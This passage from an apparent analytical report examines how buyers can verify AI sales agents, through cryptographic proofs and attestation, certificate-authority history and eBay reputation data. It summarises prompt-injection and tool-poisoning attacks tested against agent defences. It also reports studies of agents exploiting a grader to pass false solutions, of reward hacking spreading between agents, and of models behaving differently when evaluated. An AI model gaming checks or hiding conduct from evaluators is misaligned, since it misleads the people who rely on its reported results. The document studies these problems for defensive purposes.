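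The prototype first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's settings match a record on a blockchain, and then that each turn of the conversation followed the registered program. On an ordinary Apple M1 computer, the first proof took 15 seconds, the second took 31 seconds, and the third took 38 to 40 seconds per turn, so a three-turn conversation needs about two minutes and 43 seconds of proving. The buyer can check each proof in 14 to 93 milliseconds. A purchase due by Friday can wait three minutes, but the deployer has to pay for the computing every time.

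The proofs also grow. Lin and colleagues measured 238 kilobytes for the face check and 1,236 after the third turn, although they argue in their appendix that the size stays constant at 150 to 250 kilobytes. If the measured growth continued, a 100-turn negotiation would end with a proof of about 25 megabytes.

They also argue, without testing it, that the design resists swapped code, replayed proofs and invented replies. The face check looks weaker than the rest because the proof covers only the comparison between two lists of numbers that describe a face. Someone who controls the machine could presumably submit the stored list instead of a fresh scan.

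Neither prototype proves what happens inside the language model. Grigor and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof that takes about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model. Lin and colleagues instead prove that a reply came from the provider's server, but didn't time that step separately.

### Checks at the moment of the deal

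A buyer can also ask an agent to show what state it is in just before they do business. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the buyer sends a random number, and the agent signs it together with credentials from issuers that have tested its model and tools. The agent then gets a small timed exercise, such as summarising a text, fetching today's date with one tool and hashing the text with another. On longer jobs, both sides also hash their copies of the conversation and compare the results, which shows whether the agent has lost track of the conversation after a restart.

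Xu and colleagues tried this on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. At the same prices, registering an agent in Lin and colleagues' scheme would cost about $7.70, plus about $5.90 for its owner. The complete check took about 13.5 seconds, with roughly half spent on blockchain look-ups and most of the rest on the exercise. This time barely changed when 50 pairs of agents ran the check at once.

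Here, too, the security claim rests on a mathematical argument, which defines readiness by outward behaviour. Any competent agent can pass the exercise, including a substitute with secret orders to cheat. Matching hashes show that the agent still has the right transcript, but not that its model is using the transcript. Comparing hashes also can't detect private instructions or memories that the buyer has never seen.

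*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) compares an agent's configuration directly with an approved one. Its November 2026 simulation has eight organisations with five agents each, built with six software frameworks. ATI adds four layers of defence. The first checks the caller's key, and the second checks its organisation's certificate. The third, attestation, compares the model, a search tool and a hash of the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) with approved versions. The fourth applies fixed rules whenever an agent reads or writes a database.

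The attacks involved two of the organisations. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on five models, using five wordings three times each, for a total of 75 trials per attack. They added the layers one at a time, and a panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No defence | Keys | + certificates | + attestation | + database rules |
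|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the defences (92%) as without them (91%). Together, the checks on a request took about 174 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call.

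The perfect scores are unsurprising, since ordinary software can easily detect that two model names differ. The zero in the first row is more informative. The substitute model did its job, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The overall figures depend on the choice of attacks, and for three of them, including the edited prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only two of the five columns and inferred the others. On the 11 attacks they ran in full, the rise was from 40% to 80%. The five models are also old and mostly small, so the first column may be a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

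A bigger reason for a buyer to be cautious is that a dishonest deployer can fake the check. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the attestation layer examined the agent that was about to answer, from inside the same process. They have also released a package in which one organisation checks a signed report from another organisation's agent, but their results don't come from that package. The report comes from the caller's own machine, so the deployer can send the approved values whatever the agent is running. The check is so fast because it relies on the deployer's claim, without the proof that takes Lin and colleagues minutes to produce. Hardware attestation could prevent this kind of faking, but the prototype doesn't include it.

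Even an honest report shows only that the agent matches what its own organisation approved, because that organisation's certificate issuer also records the approved values. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) would divide this power by using an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so that someone who takes over the operator's servers can't also vouch for different code. It is only a design so far, with proofs and performance tests left to later work.

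### When the code matches but the behaviour doesn't

Even if the supplier's agent runs the approved program on an uncompromised chip and every signature is valid, the buyer still doesn't know whether the agent will deal honestly.

An agent's program may be only a few hundred lines that pass text to a remote model. The buyer can measure those lines but not the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, because they sit on the provider's servers. A Web Proof establishes that a reply came from the provider's address, but Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider serves the model it advertises. If the provider retrains the model under the same name, or sends some requests to a cheaper one, the program's hash and the Agent Identity Document stay the same.

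The provider could run the model inside secure hardware and attest to it. The newest processors can handle leading models this way, but Grigor and colleagues think the necessary changes are usually infeasible for a large service. Xu and colleagues suggest that a credential issuer test the agent's text for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model. They didn't measure how well this works, and a test done when the agent gets its credential would miss a later change of model. For now, a buyer who checks an agent of this kind still relies on the provider's reputation for the most important part, the model.

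The supplier's deployer might leave the program unchanged but add a line to the prompt telling the agent to promise Friday delivery even when the warehouse is empty. If the approved measurement covers the prompt, the buyer will notice that something has changed but not what, because a corrected date format and an order to cheat both produce an unfamiliar hash. Somebody has to read and approve each new version, which is a lot of work if the deployer edits its prompt every day.

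Memory is even harder to verify than a prompt, which can stay fixed for weeks. An agent that remembers its customers changes with every conversation, so nobody can publish an approved value for its memory. That memory may also include a planted message, which checks on the other components do little to stop. In the simulated attacks with hidden instructions, the defences worked in about half the trials, and adding attestation made little difference because the model, tools and prompt were all exactly as approved.

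A deployer can reduce the problem by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each deal, with an approved prompt and an empty memory. The measurement then covers nearly everything except the model provider and whatever the agent reads during the deal. But the agent would no longer remember that the manufacturer always orders the same size of seal. Losing that kind of memory seems minor for a one-off purchase but serious for an assistant that has worked with the same client for a year.

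Attestation also can't improve on the inspection behind the approved value. If the testing firm tried only a few tasks, later buyers can be sure they have the agent that passed, but they still know little about how often it fails.

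## What web and software certificates show about vouching by third parties

A testing firm that vouches for the supplier's agent saves later buyers work only if they can rely on the firm. Websites have depended on this kind of arrangement since the 1990s. A browser relies on the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates, instead of investigating each unfamiliar site. The CAs, their certificates and the procedures for withdrawing them make up a public key infrastructure (PKI). A second PKI does a similar job for software. Criminals have had decades to attack both systems, so the systems' record is a good guide to how certificates for agents might fail.

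### What a website certificate proves

A website certificate binds a domain name to a public key, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To get one for its web shop, the supplier generates a key pair and sends the public key and its domain name to a certificate authority (CA). The CA asks for proof that the supplier controls the domain, usually a random value placed in a file on the site or in the domain's DNS records. The CA then signs a certificate containing the domain, the public key, and a start and end date. Software can do all this in seconds, and some CAs charge nothing.

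When a buyer connects, the shop presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the name, the dates and the signature. The signature must lead back to a root, which is a certificate authority (CA) master key that the browser's maker has approved in advance. The certificate lasts until its end date unless the CA revokes it, for example because a thief has copied the private key.

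The buyer now knows that it has an encrypted connection to whoever controls that domain, but not who that is or whether the pump seals exist. A fraudster who registers a domain controls it, and so is as entitled to a certificate as an honest shop is.

Fraudsters have noticed. About 5% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or money, had certificates in the third quarter of 2016, and 49% had them two years later, according to figures from the security firm PhishLabs that Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026 and collected certificate data for 95.4% of them. For a comparison group of 34,115 apparently harmless pages, the share was 98.6%. (Browsers might have rejected some of these certificates.)

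With figures like these, a certificate is almost no evidence that a site is honest. If one site in 100 were a phishing site, seeing a certificate would lower the estimated chance of phishing from 1% to 0.97%. A missing certificate would roughly triple the odds of phishing, although some certificates were probably missing only because a scan failed. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) found certificates for only 35.4% of 762 Danish phishing domains. But they relied on a search engine's stored records, which also lacked certificates for 11.9% of popular sites, so 35.4% is probably too low.

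People have assumed that certificates vouch for far more than they do. NetSec.News' *Rise in HTTPS Phishing Websites Detected* reports a PhishLabs survey in which 80% of consumers thought a green padlock meant a site was secure, legitimate or both.

Domain age was much more informative. Among sites with their own domains and known creation dates, Çolhak and colleagues found that 21.0% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the harmless ones were over five years old. The gap is probably exaggerated, because they drew the harmless sites from a list of well-linked domains, which tend to be old.

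If any agent can get a certificate by proving control of a key or a domain, certificates will end up equally common among honest and dishonest agents. Buyers still need them to attach a track record to the right name. Web Bot Auth already relies on website certificates when a site downloads an agent's public key.

### Who watches the issuers

Browsers accept many certificate authorities (CAs), and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. A careless CA therefore endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

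The clearest example is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose systems were hacked in 2011. According to MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security*, a single account with a weak password could control all of DigiNotar's certificate servers. The *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, states that DigiNotar discovered 128 false certificates on 19 July and revoked them immediately. It revoked another 129 by 21 July and 75 more on 27 July.

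DigiNotar missed at least one fraudulent certificate, which covered Google's sites. The hackers had deleted some of the logs, so DigiNotar didn't know everything its servers had signed. Between 4 and 29 August, about 300,000 internet addresses checked this certificate with DigiNotar, more than 99% of them in Iran, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Whoever held the certificate could have posed as Google and read those people's traffic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, learned of the problem from Google. On 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar's first discovery, Mozilla announced updates that would remove trust in DigiNotar's root (Nightingale, 2011, *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate*). Apple, Google and Microsoft did the same, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

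Browser makers have since removed other CAs for carelessness, though more slowly. The Symantec case began with a forum post in January 2017 about questionable certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google's Chrome team first heard of 127 doubtful certificates and later put the number at 30,000 or more. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists, by release, the stages in which Chrome then withdrew trust. Chrome first stopped trusting certificates issued after 1 December 2017, then those issued before June 2016, and finally all others from Symantec's old systems.

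Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust because of what Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes as six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates within three weeks of Chrome's, according to DigiCert, a competitor that was trying to win Entrust's customers. A year later, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

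| Issuer | Problem or penalty becomes public | Browsers reject new certificates | Last old certificates stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 29 August 2011 | Within days | Within days |
| Symantec | January 2017 | December 2017 (issue date) | October 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 (penalty) | 12 November 2024 (Chrome) | By mid-December 2025 |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 (penalty) | 1 August 2025 (Chrome) | By early September 2026 |

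The last two dates in the right-hand column assume that a customer renewed on the final day for the 398-day maximum then allowed. Browser makers kept accepting the older certificates because rejecting them would have harmed thousands of site owners who had done nothing wrong. For the same reason, they would probably be more patient with a large issuer. They showed DigiNotar no patience, but in that case someone was already using a false certificate against real people.

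This discipline works because a handful of browser makers decide which CAs to trust on behalf of almost everyone who uses the web. If Chrome shows a full-page warning for a CA's certificates, few websites will want them. Google isn't a neutral judge, since it runs a competing CA, Google Trust Services, but the arrangement does give someone the power to remove a bad CA.

Issuers of agent certificates have no such overseer yet, and they can't simply rely on the browsers' oversight. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* reports a Chrome policy from February 2025 that reserves approved roots for website servers, with a deadline of June 2026. An agent that contacts a shop is a client, so a certificate that identifies it in that role has to come from a different PKI. Online marketplaces, payment networks or companies like Cloudflare could decide which issuers to trust there. Unless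 they coordinate, an issuer that one of them expels can keep selling certificates to customers of the others.

### Public logs of every certificate

DigiNotar's false Google certificate stayed hidden because nobody had a complete list of what DigiNotar had signed. Certificate Transparency now provides such lists. Pelekoudas and colleagues describe it as a set of public, append-only logs of all newly issued certificates.

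The CA submits each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the site presents to the browser with the certificate. Chrome rejects public website certificates that lack these timestamps, so a certificate kept out of the logs is of little use against Chrome users. Outsiders can check that a log hasn't altered or removed old entries. A company can search the logs for its own domain and ask about any certificate it didn't order. In the Symantec case, the researcher Andrew Ayer found the questionable certificates by searching the logs.

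The logs also made the later penalties easier to enforce. An expelled CA could evade a cut-off date by writing an earlier issue date into its new certificates. Chrome therefore ignores the issue date and uses the earliest log timestamp, which the CA can't backdate without a log operator's help.

A log of agent certificates would expose an issuer that had certified an impostor under the supplier's name, provided the supplier or someone acting for it was watching the log. The log could also include the approved fingerprints of agents' programs, so that a testing firm couldn't quietly give different fingerprints to different buyers. But competitors would see how many agents the supplier runs and when it updates them. A log also wouldn't show whether an agent behaves well, just as a phishing site's certificate can appear in a web certificate log with every detail correct.

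### Withdrawing a certificate

When a CA learns that a certificate is false or that someone else has its key, it has to tell every browser. CAs first published lists of revoked certificates, which grew long and went out of date between downloads. They then offered a service that browsers could query about a single certificate, but this slowed connections and revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting. Most browsers also connected anyway if they got no response, because otherwise a fault at one CA would have made all its customers' sites unreachable. An attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the query too, so the check was weakest during an attack, when it was most needed.

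The check failed in Iran for another reason. Browsers did look up the false Google certificate, but DigiNotar had no record of it and so didn't revoke it for 25 days. Investigators could count the victims only because the service had recorded their addresses, which illustrates the privacy problem.

The industry's answer is to let certificates expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum, a group that includes certificate issuers and browser makers, voted on a proposal from Apple to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). In the initial results, 25 of 30 issuers were in favour (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The ballot also reduces how long an issuer can reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, eventually to 10 days (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). *Shorter certificates are coming* (Helme) lists the dates for the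 new lifetimes.

| Certificate issued from | Maximum lifetime (days) | Maximum reuse of a domain check (days) | Oldest possible check when the certificate expires (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 | 398 | 796 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 | 10 | 57 |

The last column adds the two before it. Under the old rules, someone who had sold a domain might have kept a working certificate for it more than two years after a CA last checked who controlled it. By 2029 the limit will be about eight weeks. DigiCert says the main benefit is that stolen keys can be used for less time. Mozilla applies the same idea to the issuers. According to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, it stops trusting their roots for websites once the keys are more than 15 years old.

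Frequent renewal requires automation, which not everyone has. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, the Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained from the vote and warned that some sites might give up encryption altogether. A 47-day certificate lifetime would still have been too long in the DigiNotar case, where the attackers needed only 25 days.

Expiry also doesn't stop a holder that misbehaves if it can renew just by proving that it still controls the domain. Çolhak and colleagues found that 92.8% of certificates for phishing sites with their own domains were valid for 91 days or less, compared with 61.3% for harmless sites. Short lifetimes evidently don't deter phishers, many of whom will have abandoned the site before the certificate expires.

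A buyer's agent can check certificates more strictly than a browser does. A person won't wait long for a web page, but an order for pump seals can wait a second while software checks whether the supplier's certificate is still valid. If the check gets no response, the agent can hold the order or buy elsewhere. The issuer could therefore withdraw a certificate with immediate effect, although an outage at the issuer would then stop every sale that depends on its certificates. For the certificate to be evidence of conduct, the issuer would also need to review complaints before renewing it, which is far more work than checking a domain.

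### Stricter labels and paid seals

CAs do sell a certificate with a more demanding check, called extended validation (EV). The CA confirms that a company legally exists and puts its name in the certificate. Browsers used to display the name next to the address. Google's researchers hid it from some Chrome users in a large field experiment and found that most measures of behaviour didn't change. In 2019 Chrome moved the name out of the address bar. The name could also mislead the few who read it. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll obtained an EV certificate for Stripe, Inc., a company he had registered in Kentucky that was unrelated to the well-known payments company of that name.

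EV-style certificates may work better between agents than they did in browsers, because software, unlike people, can read the company name every time. But the buyer's agent would also need a company number and a jurisdiction, or it could still mistake another company named Stripe for the payments company.

Other labels are meant to vouch for conduct. TRUSTe, an American company, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm that automatically visited sites, gave each one a fresh email address and installed its downloads to see what happened. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal.

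Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should increase trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it.

The explanation is adverse selection, because the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to buy reassurance. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, and its income came from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change. According to Edelman's reconstruction, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members were by January 2006. These figures apply recent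 ratings to past members, so they assume that sites' behaviour hadn't changed. Edelman suggests that users who were slow to learn kept trusting the seal because its early members were reputable, which let later members profit from it.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and its members still be worse than average, if bad sites applied often enough. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, though few visitors would have expected a certified site to install spyware. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Still, the result held after controlling for traffic and type of site, and among sites complex enough to have forms or downloads.

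BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaint record. Its sites did better on SiteAdvisor's tests, and only 3 of 287 (1.0%) failed. With so few sites, however, the advantage was not statistically significant, and among complex sites the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed the privacy seal to new ones. Careful checks cost more, and firms that would easily pass may see no reason to pay for them.

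In 2025, Chan and colleagues cited TRUSTe as a warning about agent certification and suggested overseeing certifiers and making their procedures transparent. A more direct test would follow Edelman's method. Someone not paid by the certifier could regularly buy from a random sample of certified and uncertified agents and publish both failure rates. If the certified agents do no better, buyers can ignore the certificate, and honest deployers can stop paying for it.

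### Certificates for malware

Software certificates (code-signing certificates) name a publisher rather than a domain, so the issuer has to check who the applicant is. The publisher signs its program, which lets Windows show who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. Windows also tracks the reputation of programs and their signing certificates, and warns users about unfamiliar ones. A clean certificate in a plausible name is therefore valuable to anyone spreading malware. Criminals can steal a real publisher's key, pose as an existing company, or set up a shell company, which passes the check because it legally exists.

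This trade is more than a decade old, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). A group Microsoft calls Fox Tempest turned it into a service. By May 2025, customers were uploading malware to the group's website and getting it back signed. The certificates were real and came from Microsoft's Artifact Signing service, which requires applicants to prove their identity. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) concludes that the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. The group created hundreds of accounts and more than a thousand certificates.

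One customer, a ransomware group, signed a fake Microsoft Teams installer and bought ads to steer people searching for Teams to it. The installer opened a back door into the victim's computer, and in some cases the group then deployed Rhysida, a program that encrypts files and steals data for ransom.

Each certificate was valid for 72 hours, compared with the 47 days planned for website certificates. This hardly hindered the group, which could always request another. A program's signature can also remain valid after the certificate expires, because a trusted timestamp shows that the publisher signed the program before then. Microsoft lists one of the certificates as first seen on 18 March 2026 and last seen on 11 May, 54 days later. Signed files about agents have the same weakness, which is another reason for buyers to demand a fresh signature.

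Fox Tempest charged between $5,000 and $9,000, with faster service for those who paid more. These prices roughly measure how much protection the identity check provided. A fraudster who paid $5,000 to cheat one buyer out of $1,000 would lose money, but one who cheated 100 buyers would pay only $50 per buyer. An identity check on agents would similarly deter small, isolated frauds more than large or repeated ones, unless complaints led the issuer to withdraw the certificate after the first few frauds.

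Withdrawal was slow. Microsoft began tracking the group in September 2025 and disabled accounts and revoked certificates along the way, but the group adapted, moving its customers to rented virtual machines in February 2026. On 19 May 2026, about a year after the service started, Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit, seized the website and took hundreds of the machines offline. It removed roughly 1,000 accounts and saw far fewer of the group's certificates afterwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026). Microsoft is the source for both the extent of the damage and the success of the repair, and it also issued the certificates and makes the operating system that accepted the signatures. Browser makers could stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but it is hard to see who could have done the same to Microsoft.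 A company that certifies agents, hosts them and runs the marketplace where they trade would be in the same position.

Fox Tempest also tried to move its customers to another code-signing service. A strict issuer can push bad applicants towards a laxer one, which protects buyers only if they treat the two issuers' certificates differently. Domain certificates show a milder version of this sorting. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer, supplied 68.0% of the certificates that Çolhak and colleagues found on phishing sites with their own domains, but also 38.3% of those on comparable harmless sites. It does its limited job properly, and a browser that blocked it would cut off more than a third of those harmless sites. A buyer choosing among supplier agents has more freedom than a browser, because it could accept any recognised issuer for a $50 order and, for a $5,000 one, insist on an issuer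 whose certified agents have a better record.

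## What past behaviour and ratings reveal about the next interaction

Suppose the manufacturer finds a supplier whose agent has completed n deals without a failure. This is the simplest case, and how much the record proves depends first on n.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its deals, and one deal doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean deals in a row is (1 − p)^n. After seeing such a run, a buyer can rule out any failure rate that would make it less than 5% likely, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 shows that the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

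This rule gave the limit of 1 in 1,000 for the supplier's 3,000 clean deliveries. The agent would need about 300,000 clean deals to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. In the earlier cost example, skipping a check was assumed to add a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. A buyer would need about 30,000 clean deals to support that figure from the record alone.

A long record with a few failures can be better evidence of reliability than a short record with none. After n deals without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's failure rate is about 3/n. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 7.8/n with three. An agent with three failures in 3,000 deals thus has a limit of 0.26%, while a newcomer with no failures in 40 deals has a limit of about 7%.

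A spotless record is weaker evidence of reliability if the buyer searched many agents to find it. If 1,000 agents each fail in 2% of deals, about 18 of them will, by luck, still have a clean record after 200 deals. The rule of three gives each of those 18 an upper limit of 1.5% (3/200), which is below their true failure rate.

The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same, that the next deal resembles the earlier ones, that failures are independent, and that somebody notices them. Updates can break the first assumption, as the supplier's three updates showed. The next two are doubtful because software repeats its mistakes. If the supplier's agent misreads drawings dimensioned in inches, and its first 3,000 orders were all metric, it will fail on the first order in inches and every one after. The 3,000 metric deliveries give little more evidence about how it handles inches than one would.

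Unnoticed failures are easier to allow for, at least in theory. If customers report only a fraction q of failures, the limit on the failure rate after n deliveries becomes 3/(q × n). If they report one failure in ten, the 3,000 deliveries rule out only failure rates above 1%.

Automatic checks can miss failures on a large scale. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a simulation in which 100 Google DeepMind agents worked together on 71 open problems. They correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader, and the method spread through the agents' shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents used it to pass the other 34 problems with false solutions. The grader's log would have shown all 71 as solved.

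Identical copies of an AI agent can pool their records, which is one big advantage agents have over people. An agent that makes ten deals a day would need 82 years to complete 300,000. A thousand copies would need a month, and a failure by any of them would warn the customers of all the others. But pooling works only if the copies have the same model, prompt and tools, and they may also need to have read similar things.

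### A record earned alone

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far an agent's conduct depends on the other agents around it. The 17 preregistered experiments involved six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault. The only way to pass was to cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required, and the instructions forbade this.

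When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a file showing each member's previous work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A buyer who knew only how these agents behaved alone would have underestimated how much they cheated when others set a bad example by a factor of 13. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Even without a bad example, one sentence in the instructions could make a large difference. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not told this.

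Results differed for other models. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the file showed no accepted cheat and 86% when it showed one. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% and 58% did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, 84 clean cases are still consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, but Opus was clearly much less likely to copy the cheat.

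Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the file also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The bad influence may not last long. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A supplier's record may therefore transfer better to new settings if it starts a fresh instance for each sale than if its agent carries months of conversations with other sellers.

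Vaid used one kind of task throughout, used one model in 14 of the experiments, and planted the first cheat in most of them. Sales agents that read one another's false delivery promises might be less likely to copy them than Vaid's agents were, or more likely. Still, a useful record should include whether the agent worked alone and whose work it could see. For a buyer who plans to put an agent in a shared workspace, 300,000 clean deals made in isolation could be weaker evidence than a few hundred made in a similar workspace.

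Records from formal tests have a related weakness. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

### What ratings were worth on eBay

Most deals produce no clear count of failures, only the feedback customers choose to give. The auction site eBay has collected such feedback since the 1990s, and its records show how well ratings predict a seller's behaviour and how much buyers take them into account. In its original system, buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale.

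Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on a reputation system like eBay's. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under his established name and the other under a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks and gave buyers the same service under every name.

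In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new ones. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name, or about $1.23 on the median price of $14.99. The result was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044). The public record may not explain the whole difference, because people who had rated Swanson before accounted for 24% of the bidding under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

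In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, saying the goods were not as described. They then compared these accounts with new ones without complaints over 35 more pairs. The accounts without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints sold 14, and there was no sign that buyers paid the second group less. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

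But a blemish early in a seller's record did predict further complaints. Resnick and colleagues looked at eBay sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. The share of sales that led to a neutral or negative rating was 0.71% (21 of 2,948) for sellers with no earlier blemish and 2.50% (7 of 280) for those with exactly one. For sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one old blemish made no detectable difference, as would be expected when it is such a small part of the record.

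The most likely reason buyers missed the warning is that eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. Buyers had to click to see the complaints, and most buyers probably didn't. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

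Cabral and Hortaçsu followed the rating histories of 819 sellers of coins, laptops and toys, using the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales. Sales grew by 7% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 7% a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less. They explain this with a model in which some sellers work hard to protect a perfect record and stop trying once they lose it.

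Buyers have reason to give recent ratings more weight than old ones. Sellers also received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before they left eBay, so their last customers tended to get worse service even though they saw the longest record.

The 8% postcard premium looks large compared with the reported risk. If 0.71% of a small seller's sales went wrong, and each of those buyers lost the whole price, a fair discount would be only about 0.7%. Perhaps buyers were overcautious, or perhaps most bad sales never showed up in the ratings.

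### Silence and generous ratings

There is good evidence that ratings miss a lot. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's data, only 0.9% of the average seller's ratings were negative, and the median seller had one negative rating and 397 positive ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser had earlier found that only about half of eBay's buyers left a rating. The buyers who didn't were not a random sample. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes buyers who have a bad experience and leave the site without rating anyone, which also harms honest sellers.

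In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis rate sellers by "effective percentage positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so unrated sales lower the score. Suppose two sellers each have 1,000 sales and no negative ratings, but one has 700 positive ratings and the other has 500. The usual percentage of positive ratings is 100% for both, while the effective percentage is 70% for the first and 50% for the second. The gap probably reflects unhappy customers who left no rating.

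They tested the measure by changing eBay's search results so that one group of buyers saw more listings from sellers with high effective percentages than a control group did. Buyers in the first group were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. eBay didn't display the measure, so the buyers were reacting to better service rather than a higher score.

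Some unhappy customers still leave a favourable rating. When Fradkin and colleagues studied the home-rental site Airbnb in 2017, 20% of guests who privately said they wouldn't recommend a host rated the host favourably in public. On eBay, some buyers feared that sellers would retaliate with a bad rating. Economists found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay changed its rules to prevent this.

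*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) says it is still unclear, in general, how many transactions it takes for ratings to separate good sellers from bad ones. One reason it gives is that outsiders see the ratings but not the experiences behind them.

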